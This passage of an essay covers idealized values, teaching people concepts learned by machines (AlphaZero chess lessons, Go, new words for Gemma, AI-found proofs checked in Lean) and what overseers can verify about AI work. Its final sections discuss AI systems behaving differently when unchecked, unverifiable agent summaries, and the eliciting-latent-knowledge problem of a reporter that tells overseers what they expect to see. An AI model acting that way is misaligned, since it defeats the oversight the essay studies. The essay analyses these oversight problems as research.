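He also took up the question of whether a team could make up for the limits of its members. In one of his schemes, a person answers a question with the help of copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. To make the question precise, he defines when one set of beliefs, E₁, *dominates* another, E₂, in the eyes of an observer with expectations E. For every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two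 sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

If the observer hears that E₁ puts the number of baskets at 23 and E₂ puts it at 20, she expects 23. A method of answering questions is universal if, for any computation, a suitably scaled version of the method dominates every belief one could reasonably attribute to that computation.

Whether a scheme is universal depends on the observer. Christiano notes that a debate judged by someone else cannot be universal from his point of view unless he thinks the judge knows everything he does. He leaves open whether the idealized versions of his schemes are universal, and thinks none of the practical versions are plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

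Counting gives a small example (not Christiano's) of a team that can do more than its members. Five people sit in a row, and none of them can keep exact track of more than three things. The person at the right end raises a finger for each basket that arrives. At every third basket, she lowers her fingers and taps her neighbour, who raises a finger for each tap and follows the same rule with the next person. After 97 baskets, the fingers showing from left to right are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1, because 97 = 81 + 9 + 6 + 1. The five people can register any number up to 242 this way. They can later lay out the same number of hooks by repeating the routine until the fingers match.

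Nobody in the row needs a numeral or knows that there are 97 baskets, but someone had to invent the routine. A thousand copies of one man all lack the same tools at the start, so they are no better off than he is until one of them thinks of the routine.

### Objections to idealized selves

David Sobel objected in 1994 that a fully informed adviser would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside, and that one person may be unable to hold all this knowledge at once. Some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them does not know the alternatives. An adviser who remembers years of using money cannot experience a life without it the way someone who has never used it does. She might forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but it is unclear why her preference at that moment should determine which life is best.

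Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that gaining so much information could change a person so deeply that her advice would have no authority over her earlier self. L. A. Paul raises a related problem for ordinary decisions. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. People cannot choose such an experience by predicting how much they will like it, because they don't yet know what it is like and will later judge it by different standards. Paul suggests that they can still choose it in order to find out who they will become.

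Idealizing a person's values also risks circularity, because someone has to decide which changes improve her and which merely alter her. Her approval afterwards is a poor test, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem and says that one cannot define wisdom by asking what a wiser self would call wise, and has to start from simpler changes such as knowing more. But the order in which people learn facts may affect what they end up valuing.

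Defenders of idealization can reply that nobody needs full information to choose a box, and that an adviser who knows only what bears on the decision is still recognisably the same person. They can also hope that people would reach similar values whatever order they learned things in, or treat idealized selves as advisers whom the actual person is free to ignore. These replies are persuasive when the person could follow the adviser's explanation, but much less so otherwise.

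### Twenty-three baskets and twenty hooks

None of these writers discusses number words, so the following case and the inferences from it are not theirs. A man whose language has no numerals trades Brazil nuts to a river trader, who has promised him a fish hook for each basket. Over a season the man delivers 23 baskets, one or two at a time, and at the end the trader hands him 20 hooks. The man wants to know whether the trader is cheating him, but the baskets are gone, so he cannot lay a hook beside each one.

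If he estimates both quantities with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, the standard deviation is 3.45 for the baskets and 3 for the hooks. The standard deviation of the difference between his two estimates is √(3.45² + 3²), or about 4.6. The hooks will seem too few about 74% of the time, but they would also seem too few half the time if the trader had given him all 23. His suspicion raises the odds that he is three hooks short by a factor of only about 1.5.

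The simplest way to idealize him is to tell him the answer. A neighbour who counted the baskets tells him that the trader still owes him hooks, and puts three on the ground to show how many. The man can see exactly how many that is. He would probably want those hooks, or a different trader. As in the case of Fred and the diamond, this idealization stays close to the man as he is now. But he has to trust his neighbour's count, and next season he will need to ask again.

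Suppose instead that the neighbour had given him a stick at the start of the season and shown him how to cut a notch for each basket. At the end of the season he lays a hook on each notch and finds three notches bare. Nearly all the Pirahã adults whom Frank and colleagues tested could match objects one to one, so he would probably understand the stick quickly, though he might need practice to use it reliably. He can now check the trader himself, and he may decide to keep the same trader on condition that both of them watch him cut each notch. He can also use the stick for simple prices by cutting two notches for a basket worth two hooks.

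We could idealize him more drastically by supposing that he had gone to school from the age of six. He would be able to count, would probably speak Portuguese, and might know what the nuts sell for in town. He might then consider one hook per basket a bad bargain, even if the trader hands over every hook he owes, and ask for money instead. He might not gather nuts at all. The cookie experiment with Tsimane' children suggests that learning to count may change what people consider fair. If it does, the schooled man might also have a different idea of cheating, and object to a bargain that the actual man accepts, or accept one that the actual man objects to.

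Finally, the whole community might develop numerals over several generations, either by borrowing them from Portuguese or by building them from words for hands and feet. Its members might then want to agree on common prices, buy their own boat, or stop dealing with traders. But the man would have died by then, so these would be his great-grandchildren's wishes.

| Idealization | What someone might then want | Whose wish it is |
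|---|---|---|
| Tell him the answer | The three missing hooks, or another trader | The man's |
| Give him a tally stick | The same trader, with a notch for every basket | The man's, after some practice |
| Imagine a childhood with schooling | Money instead of hooks, or other work | A man with another upbringing |
| Let the community develop numerals | Common prices, a boat, or no trade | His descendants' |

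These wishes are guesses, but they only need to be possible for the procedures to give different results. The belief wouldn't vary in this way, because anyone who counted correctly, with whatever tools, would find that 23 baskets went out and 20 hooks came back. The baskets and hooks determine the correct count, but nothing comparable determines what the man should want to do about it. Idealizing a belief is therefore safer, though people still have to agree on a question. "How many hooks are missing?" has one answer, while the answer to "Is he cheating me?" depends partly on what counts as a fair bargain.

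Telling the man the answer or giving him a stick leaves his memories, friendships and customs in place, but a different childhood would remove the years in which he became who he is. Yudkowsky's examples all start from the present person. He imagines adding knowledge to an existing mind, having it think for a year, or watching its opinions as it grows up for another fifty. Imagining that the man's culture had a history of numerals is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of people growing up further together, but the result would describe what people in a changed culture want rather than what this man wants.

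The actual man does not want to be cheated, and that wish needs no extrapolation. Someone could act on it by giving him the stick or by making the trader keep honest records. That would follow Yudkowsky's preference for wishes a person would readily recognise, without anyone having to decide whether the man should have gone to school.

### If the ceiling is a fixed limit

If no teaching or device could ever enable the man to use an exact record of 23 baskets, a thousand more years of thought would leave him with the same rough estimate, and more facts would not help if he could not use them. Idealizing him further would require altering his mind or letting another mind decide. The research on number gives no reason to believe that anyone who can match objects has this limit, but some other concept might be out of reach for everybody.

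Rosati's objection is strongest when the limit is fixed, because the man could never follow the reasons of his altered self. If he only lacks a tool, he can learn to use it and then check the adviser's reasons. Yudkowsky writes that he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason to do it. A good record might be such a reason. If a neighbour's counts had been right every time the man could check them with a stick, he would have some grounds for trusting the neighbour with an account too complicated for the stick. He would still be taking a risk, because a neighbour who counts nuts honestly might still lie about debts.

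Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows that idealizing a mind's values may require someone else to decide a great deal. An infant's parents want it to become an adult, but the infant has no such wish, so a machine that extrapolated only the infant's own mind might produce something quite unlike a grown person. Yudkowsky suggests that people may one day define acceptable starting states and require every mind to reach one before it chooses its own direction, much as a six-year-old has to grow up first. Extending this to adults who do not count would be a serious mistake, because they are not children and already have aims, responsibilities and reasons.

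Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values as a result. If people have a fixed limit on moral understanding, deferring to them might be the only way to get beyond it, but if people only lack some tool, they would be giving away decisions they could have learned to make.

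People rarely know in advance whether a person's limit is fixed or whether lessons and tools could overcome it. Teaching someone with a fixed limit wastes time and may cause frustration, but altering a person's mind or transferring their decisions, when a notched stick would have been enough, may be irreversible. That is a good reason to try lessons and tools first, and for longer than one course of evening classes.

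### If a tool is missing

More time and information may not be enough to improve a person's understanding, even when no fixed limit stands in the way. The Nicaraguan homesigners had lived for more than twenty years among people who counted, and still had no counting sequence. If a machine simulated the nut gatherer thinking alone for a thousand years, he might never develop numerals. He could also invent some, though even GC, the self-taught Tsimane' seller, had grown up with a language that already had them. Yudkowsky rightly refuses to extrapolate people as if each made decisions alone in a padded cell. The homesigners' experience suggests that living among other people is not enough either, unless those people can share a tool such as counting.

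Whoever designs the idealization procedure has to choose the tools, and the choice affects the result. A tally stick keeps a record that anyone can inspect, but it is awkward for comparing many prices. Numerals make comparison easy but leave no record unless they are written down. Tools also make some thoughts easier than others, as prices in multiples of five seem to have done for the Tsimane' sellers.

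The order in which the man gets his tools and facts also matters, because he could end up with the same ones in either order and still want different things from the trader. If he gets the stick first and finds the trader honest for ten seasons, he may see no reason to study arithmetic. If he first learns numerals from the trader's price list, he may come to regard those prices as natural.

People who learn numerals early may become more accurate, as the Nicaraguan signers did. But a child at school takes in much else along with the numerals before she has settled aims of her own, whereas an adult already has hers. Starting early may therefore produce a more capable adviser, but it preserves less of the person the adviser is supposed to serve.

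The man can most easily consent to the stick, because he can watch someone use it and then decide. He cannot judge a whole education this way, which is the problem Paul raises. Still, people can agree to learn something unfamiliar when they know what they want it for. The Pirahã villagers who asked for lessons in 1980 could not have known what thinking with numerals is like, but they could have judged afterwards whether the lessons had helped them deal with the traders.

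One might therefore proceed in small steps and ask the person before each one whether to go on. This protects him from sudden change but not from gradual change, because each step slightly alters the values he uses to answer, and a series of willing answers could take him somewhere he would have refused to go at the start. It helps to ask him at the beginning what he does not want to lose. If he later stops caring about those things, there may be no neutral way to decide between his earlier and later views.

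Numerals are a shared tool, so his agreement may also change how his neighbours trade, share and remember debts. In Yudkowsky's scheme for settling conflicts between people's preferences, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. That gives a minority some protection, but someone still has to judge how strong and clear each preference is.

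### People who decline the tool

Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of other people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. But he bases the rule for friends on people being bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. A machine might have neither weakness, and he allows it to override a present decision that the person's future self would look back on with horror.

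The difficulty remains even when predictions are accurate. A machine might correctly predict both that the nut gatherer would be glad of his schooling if he had it and that he would be glad to have done without it if he did not. These predictions would not settle which of the two men the machine should serve. Yudkowsky's test works better when only one of the choices leads to regret, as with the diamond.

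A man who does not want to learn numerals has not agreed to let traders cheat him. He might accept a tally stick, a trusted neighbour who counts, or a public list of prices. A procedure for idealizing his values should account for both his refusal and what he wants from the trade. It should not treat the refusal as mere ignorance and correct it by imagining him educated, nor should it assume that the refusal settles what he wants.

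Some refusals deserve more weight than others. A person who has used a tool for a year and then stopped using it knows more about it than someone who has only heard of it. People who give up because they think they cannot learn, as the villagers of 1980 reportedly did, might welcome a better teacher. People may also object to someone else's learning. Everett said he had seen villagers shun a boy who had learned to count. If so, someone would have had to ask both the boy and the rest of the community to find out what he wanted and what his learning meant to the others.

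People who count can test their view of such refusals by imagining that a more capable mind offered them a tool whose value they could not understand until they had used it for years. Many would ask which of their existing problems it would solve, whether they could try a small part of it and stop, and how refusing would affect their say in things.

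## Experiments in teaching people what machines have discovered

In chess, Go and parts of mathematics, people can already learn from systems that outperform them. *Concept transfer* means teaching people a concept that a machine has learned but people have not. It is the closest existing test of whether teaching can close a gap between people and a more capable mind.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four of the world's best chess players concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The first version of their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, dates from October 2023. What AlphaZero learned overlaps a good deal with human chess knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022)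 could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network, although it had not been trained on any human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not have.

### Finding a concept without a name

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, *v*, and measured how strongly a position shows the concept by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written *v·z*. To find *v*, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They required, at every step *t*,

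*v·z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v·z*ₜ⁻

where the plus sign marks the chosen line and the minus sign the worse one. If the chosen line kept making White's pieces more active, for example, *v* might track piece activity. Among the lists that met this condition, they looked for one with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that the concept would contain little irrelevant information.

Researchers searched for ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. An idea that only the stronger version used had probably emerged late in training, so it was less likely to be elementary.

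Most of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether AlphaZero could teach each concept to an earlier version of itself that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

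The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each *v* first from the patterns that grandmasters' games produce in the network, then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty test because grandmasters rarely reach the positions where it matters, even if they would recognise the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be related to well-known ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. They count a concept as new if it involves using such ideas in positions where people would not think of them.

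### Lessons for four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each was tested on three or four concepts that the others weren't given, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The players first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

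| Player | Correct before the lessons | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently because it divides the one extra correct answer by 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens the Black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be lost without that pawn move.

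The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lessons and two of four afterwards. Commenting on another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move useful but said the plan behind it was "not natural". Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

### How much the scores prove

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small if it describes the variation among the 13 concepts, because whole-puzzle changes with this pattern and average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Luck is still an unlikely explanation,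 but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

Practice is harder to rule out. The puzzles in the final test were new, so the players could not have remembered the answers. But they might have noticed that AlphaZero often chooses a quiet move where people would attack, which would help with any of its puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level already search for non-obvious moves. However, the four players matched AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the first puzzles, so they still had plenty to learn about the kind of move that scored well on this test.

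A control group could have shown whether the lessons taught the players a specific concept or a general style. The researchers used random positions as a control for the student network, but they describe no control for the players. Adding one would not have required more grandmasters. Each concept went to only one player, so the other three could have tried that concept's final puzzles after studying their own concepts. If they had done as well as the player who had studied it, the lessons would have taught a general style.

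The study is good evidence that the strongest human players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples and apply it in new positions, but it does not establish that they acquired the 13 concepts. It also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before the lessons and chose exceptional learners. The lack of improvement on five concepts is also poor evidence of a fixed limit, since each player had little time and saw only four examples of each concept.

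### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move. Anyone can play the same move in the same position, but a player who had the concept would also know in which other positions a similar move is good.

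Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* by using a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

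This sample is much larger than four grandmasters, but it is weaker evidence of what the players understood. The programs became available to the whole profession, so no comparable group went without them. Because a program rated the moves, players could also score well by memorising what programs play. But memory alone is unlikely to explain the improvement in new moves, because Go games soon reach positions that no one has studied. Some players probably learned ideas that they could apply themselves.

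### New words for what machines know

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will need new words to understand AI systems, and that familiar words can mislead. If researchers find a pattern in a network that resembles sentiment and call it "sentiment", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by the word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary language might do instead, but it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. Raised fingers are similarly cumbersome and hard to combine compared with numerals.

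The researchers add a new word to a language model, which represents every word as a list of numbers. They adjust the new word's numbers until the model gives the desired kind of answer to requests containing the word, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. One of their new words taught the model a human concept, variety. When they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the request, its guesses became far more varied.

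Another word was meant to teach people Gemma's own standard of a good answer. The researchers trained the word to stand for that standard, using answers that Gemma itself had scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" by this standard, Gemma declined to give unsafe recipes. Gemma often scored refusals lowest. But Gemma's average scores differed only slightly across 50 answers of each kind, at 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

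In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked Gemma what its new words meant. They had trained seven words for simple properties, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the longer explanations closed 83%. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the explanation closed only 32%.

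Some of the explanations worked for machines but would puzzle a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini, from a median of 37 sentences to four.

A person can use "lack" this way without learning a new concept, because she already knows what a short answer is. Most of the trained words stood for things that people understand. The most promising exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead of the word. These experiments tested only machines, so it is unknown whether people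 could learn the same concept. Researchers could find out much as they did in chess, by showing people pairs of answers, telling them which one the stronger model gave a higher probability, and then testing them on new pairs.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. For example, a child may recite the number words to ten but hand over a fistful of fish when asked for five. She can learn more because she can check for herself, by counting, whether "five" applies. People have no comparable routine for most machine concepts, so they would have to ask the machine each time. Both speakers in a conversation can also use a number word, whereas Gemma in these experiments could respond to the new words but could not produce them.

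*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) removes that last restriction. The researchers train a model to read and produce a new word for a trait, then use the word as the model's only standing instruction during further training, and remove it before people use the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) also treats new words chiefly as a way to control a model. Teaching people has received less attention. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should track what a user knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to fit. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would reply.

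### Simpler proofs within days

Mathematicians have an easier task than the grandmasters in one respect, because a proof comes with reasons in a language they already share. One of OpenAI's models found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the company published it on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In the new algorithm, the exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*.

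Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, though with a somewhat slower algorithm. Bernardo Subercaseaux had pointed out a further consequence, a faster way to simulate machines that can explore many possibilities at once. By 22 November Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had used a graduate-level account to outline the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A week later, Cook (2026) reported another, simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

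Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to use a faster method. OpenAI's paper does not mention this limit.

These responses required different degrees of understanding. People can often draw consequences from a theorem without knowing why it is true. Szeider had to read the algorithm's settings closely, but the calculation did not depend on judging the proof. A simpler proof is stronger evidence of understanding, because the person who writes it has to know which parts of the original the argument needs. Even this evidence has become less reliable, since a mathematician can now ask an AI model to simplify the proof.

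### Knowing that a theorem is true

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. In 1985, as a new graduate student, he worked through a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he believed he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

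A person has learned a result when she knows it is true and can use it as a premise. She has gained a concept when she can also use the idea behind the result, for example to see which other problems it might solve or to predict where it will fail. Fortnow had learned Håstad's result in 1985 without gaining the concept. Similarly, the Tsimane' full counters who could not add one had a reliable procedure but lacked a general idea of number.

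Mathematicians can use a result long before they understand it. Fortnow concluded that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was dead without having verified the refutation. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the same blog, begins by assuming that the recent AI proofs are correct. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels papers by how well people understand them, and this one is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematicians worked this way before AI, too. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs by human authors and trusted that others had read them.

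Experts have gone further with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which a startup's AI system proved in early November 2026. The theorem limits how much less of its data a quantum computer can read than an ordinary computer would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. People could therefore understand a proof that they had failed for years to find. If the experts have also gained a concept from it, they should begin to use its ideas to prove other theorems.

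They may not have much time for that before the next result arrives. When his students told him that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been disproved, Aaronson (2026) wrote: "Even as we struggle to digest the previous courses, the endless buffet continues!" On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers. At a week per paper, one reader would need over 13 years to read them. Mathematicians can divide the papers among themselves, but they still have to choose which ones to study. People could therefore understand a shrinking share of mathematics even if they were able to understand each proof individually.

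### Asking authors to explain their papers

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has also made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

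Universities face the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?*, a November post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

A video is a weaker test than an interview, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. An interviewer can change one of the theorem's assumptions and ask which step of the proof would fail. The chess study's final test similarly required players to find moves in positions they had never seen.

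## What overseers can check without sharing a system's concepts

An interviewer can test a mathematician this way only if she understands the theorem. People who oversee AI systems may have to approve a proof, a program or a plan that depends on a concept they lack. They can't judge the concept, but they may be able to check some of what the system does with it. Pirahã men, who don't count, have long been in a similar position when they trade with riverboat traders who do.

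### Judging traders without counting

Riverboats visit the Pirahã villages every Brazil nut season. According to Everett, the men know all the traders by name and consider some more honest than others, based on how much the traders give them for their nuts. Everett's own later opinions of the traders always agreed with the men's.

Individual deals were much less exact. A man might ask for a whole roll of tobacco in exchange for a small sack of nuts, or a small piece for a large sack. Afterwards the men remembered which items they had received, but not the exact quantities. They described the deal to Everett and to other villagers to find out whether it was good.

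People who cannot check an individual deal might still be able to rank traders by estimating. In the earlier example, a man delivers 23 baskets and should get 23 hooks. Suppose he calls the trader dishonest whenever the hooks seem at least 1.5 too few. If a dishonest trader gives 20 hooks and an honest one gives 23, he will judge either trader correctly about 62% of the time after one season. If he could average his impressions over ten seasons, or pool them with nine other men who had made similar deals, he would be right about 84% of the time. Villagers could pool their impressions by talking deals over with each other.

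Reputation compares traders with one another, so if they all underpaid by the same amount, none would stand out, however many deals they made. Everett's evidence is also thin. He does not say how many traders he judged or how he judged them, and he may have relied on the same signs the men used.

People also judge AI systems by reputation. If a system has done well on tasks they could check, they trust it with some tasks they cannot. A good record is useful evidence when the unchecked tasks resemble the checked ones, but it is of little use if the system behaves differently when nobody can check, or if every available system has the same fault.

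### Checks with both sides in view

Nearly all the Pirahã adults in Xagiopai could lay out exactly as many balloons as there were spools in a row when they could put a balloon beside each spool, but they often failed when the spools were hidden.

Some checks on machines also keep both things being compared in view. If a system factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer without knowing how the system found it. If it gives values that are meant to make a long logical formula true, a person can check the formula one clause at a time without grasping it as a whole. In both cases, the overseer needs the concept of a correct match but not the concepts the system used to find the answer.

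Other checks resemble the task with hidden spools. Suppose an AI agent works on a large program for a day and then writes a summary. The overseer can compare the summary with her instructions, but she can't see most of the work and has only the agent's account of it. A ten-year plan is even harder to check, because its results do not exist yet.

A complete log of the agent's commands would be like a tally stick, with a notch for every action. The trader's customer knows that each notch stands for a basket and that each basket earns a hook, but an overseer with a log of 10,000 commands may not know what to match them against. Three commands may cause harm together even though each looks harmless on its own.

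### What a proof checker confirms

Proof checkers are the best existing example of checking something exactly without understanding it. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write out a mathematical proof. Lean then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Mathematicians have therefore had to rely partly on one another's reputations. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks mathematicians like it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

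Someone who relies on Lean does not need to understand the proof, but she does need to know what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives this example of a statement that Lean accepts as well formed:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could get Lean to accept a proof of it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and the reader might think it had confirmed something harder.

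A short statement can also depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines to know what the Lean version states. One writer who posted about the proof had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. A proof is good evidence against a definition that makes the theorem false, but weaker evidence against one that makes it too easy to prove.

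OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 show both the value of checking and its limits. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours. These three had a sign error and no Lean code. A checker would have rejected any step with a wrong sign, because such a mistake lies entirely within the proof.

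But a paper can come with correct Lean code that does not prove its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres are a milder case. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers go further and conclude that there are infinitely many.

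Running the checker can itself be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his or her computer's memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to write mathematics in such languages, but warns that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

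Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. A mathematician must still check that the statement matches what she meant, which Lean cannot do for her because her meaning is in her head. She can therefore rely on Lean without understanding the concepts in the proof, but she must understand those in the statement. This matters for oversight outside mathematics because nobody has written a formal statement that means "this plan will not harm anyone", and people would need the concepts they might be missing to write one.

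### Asking a system what it knows

An AI system may contain information that something has gone wrong even when every sign its overseers can read looks normal. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, published a report on this problem, calling it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The report describes a hypothetical machine that protects a diamond in a vault by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People then choose the series whose footage they like best. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would still see a diamond in the predicted footage, even though the machine may have had to model the theft to make that prediction.

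People could train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about the information the machine holds, using cases where they were sure of the answers. But a reporter that translates this information into human terms would do no better in training than one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two reporters would disagree only when the footage would fool people, and people cannot include such cases in the training because they don't know the right answers.

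Using more careful human judges only postpones the problem. If people add cases that took an expert a week to settle, the second reporter can learn to predict what an expert would conclude after a week. The two reporters then disagree only on cases that would still fool the expert.

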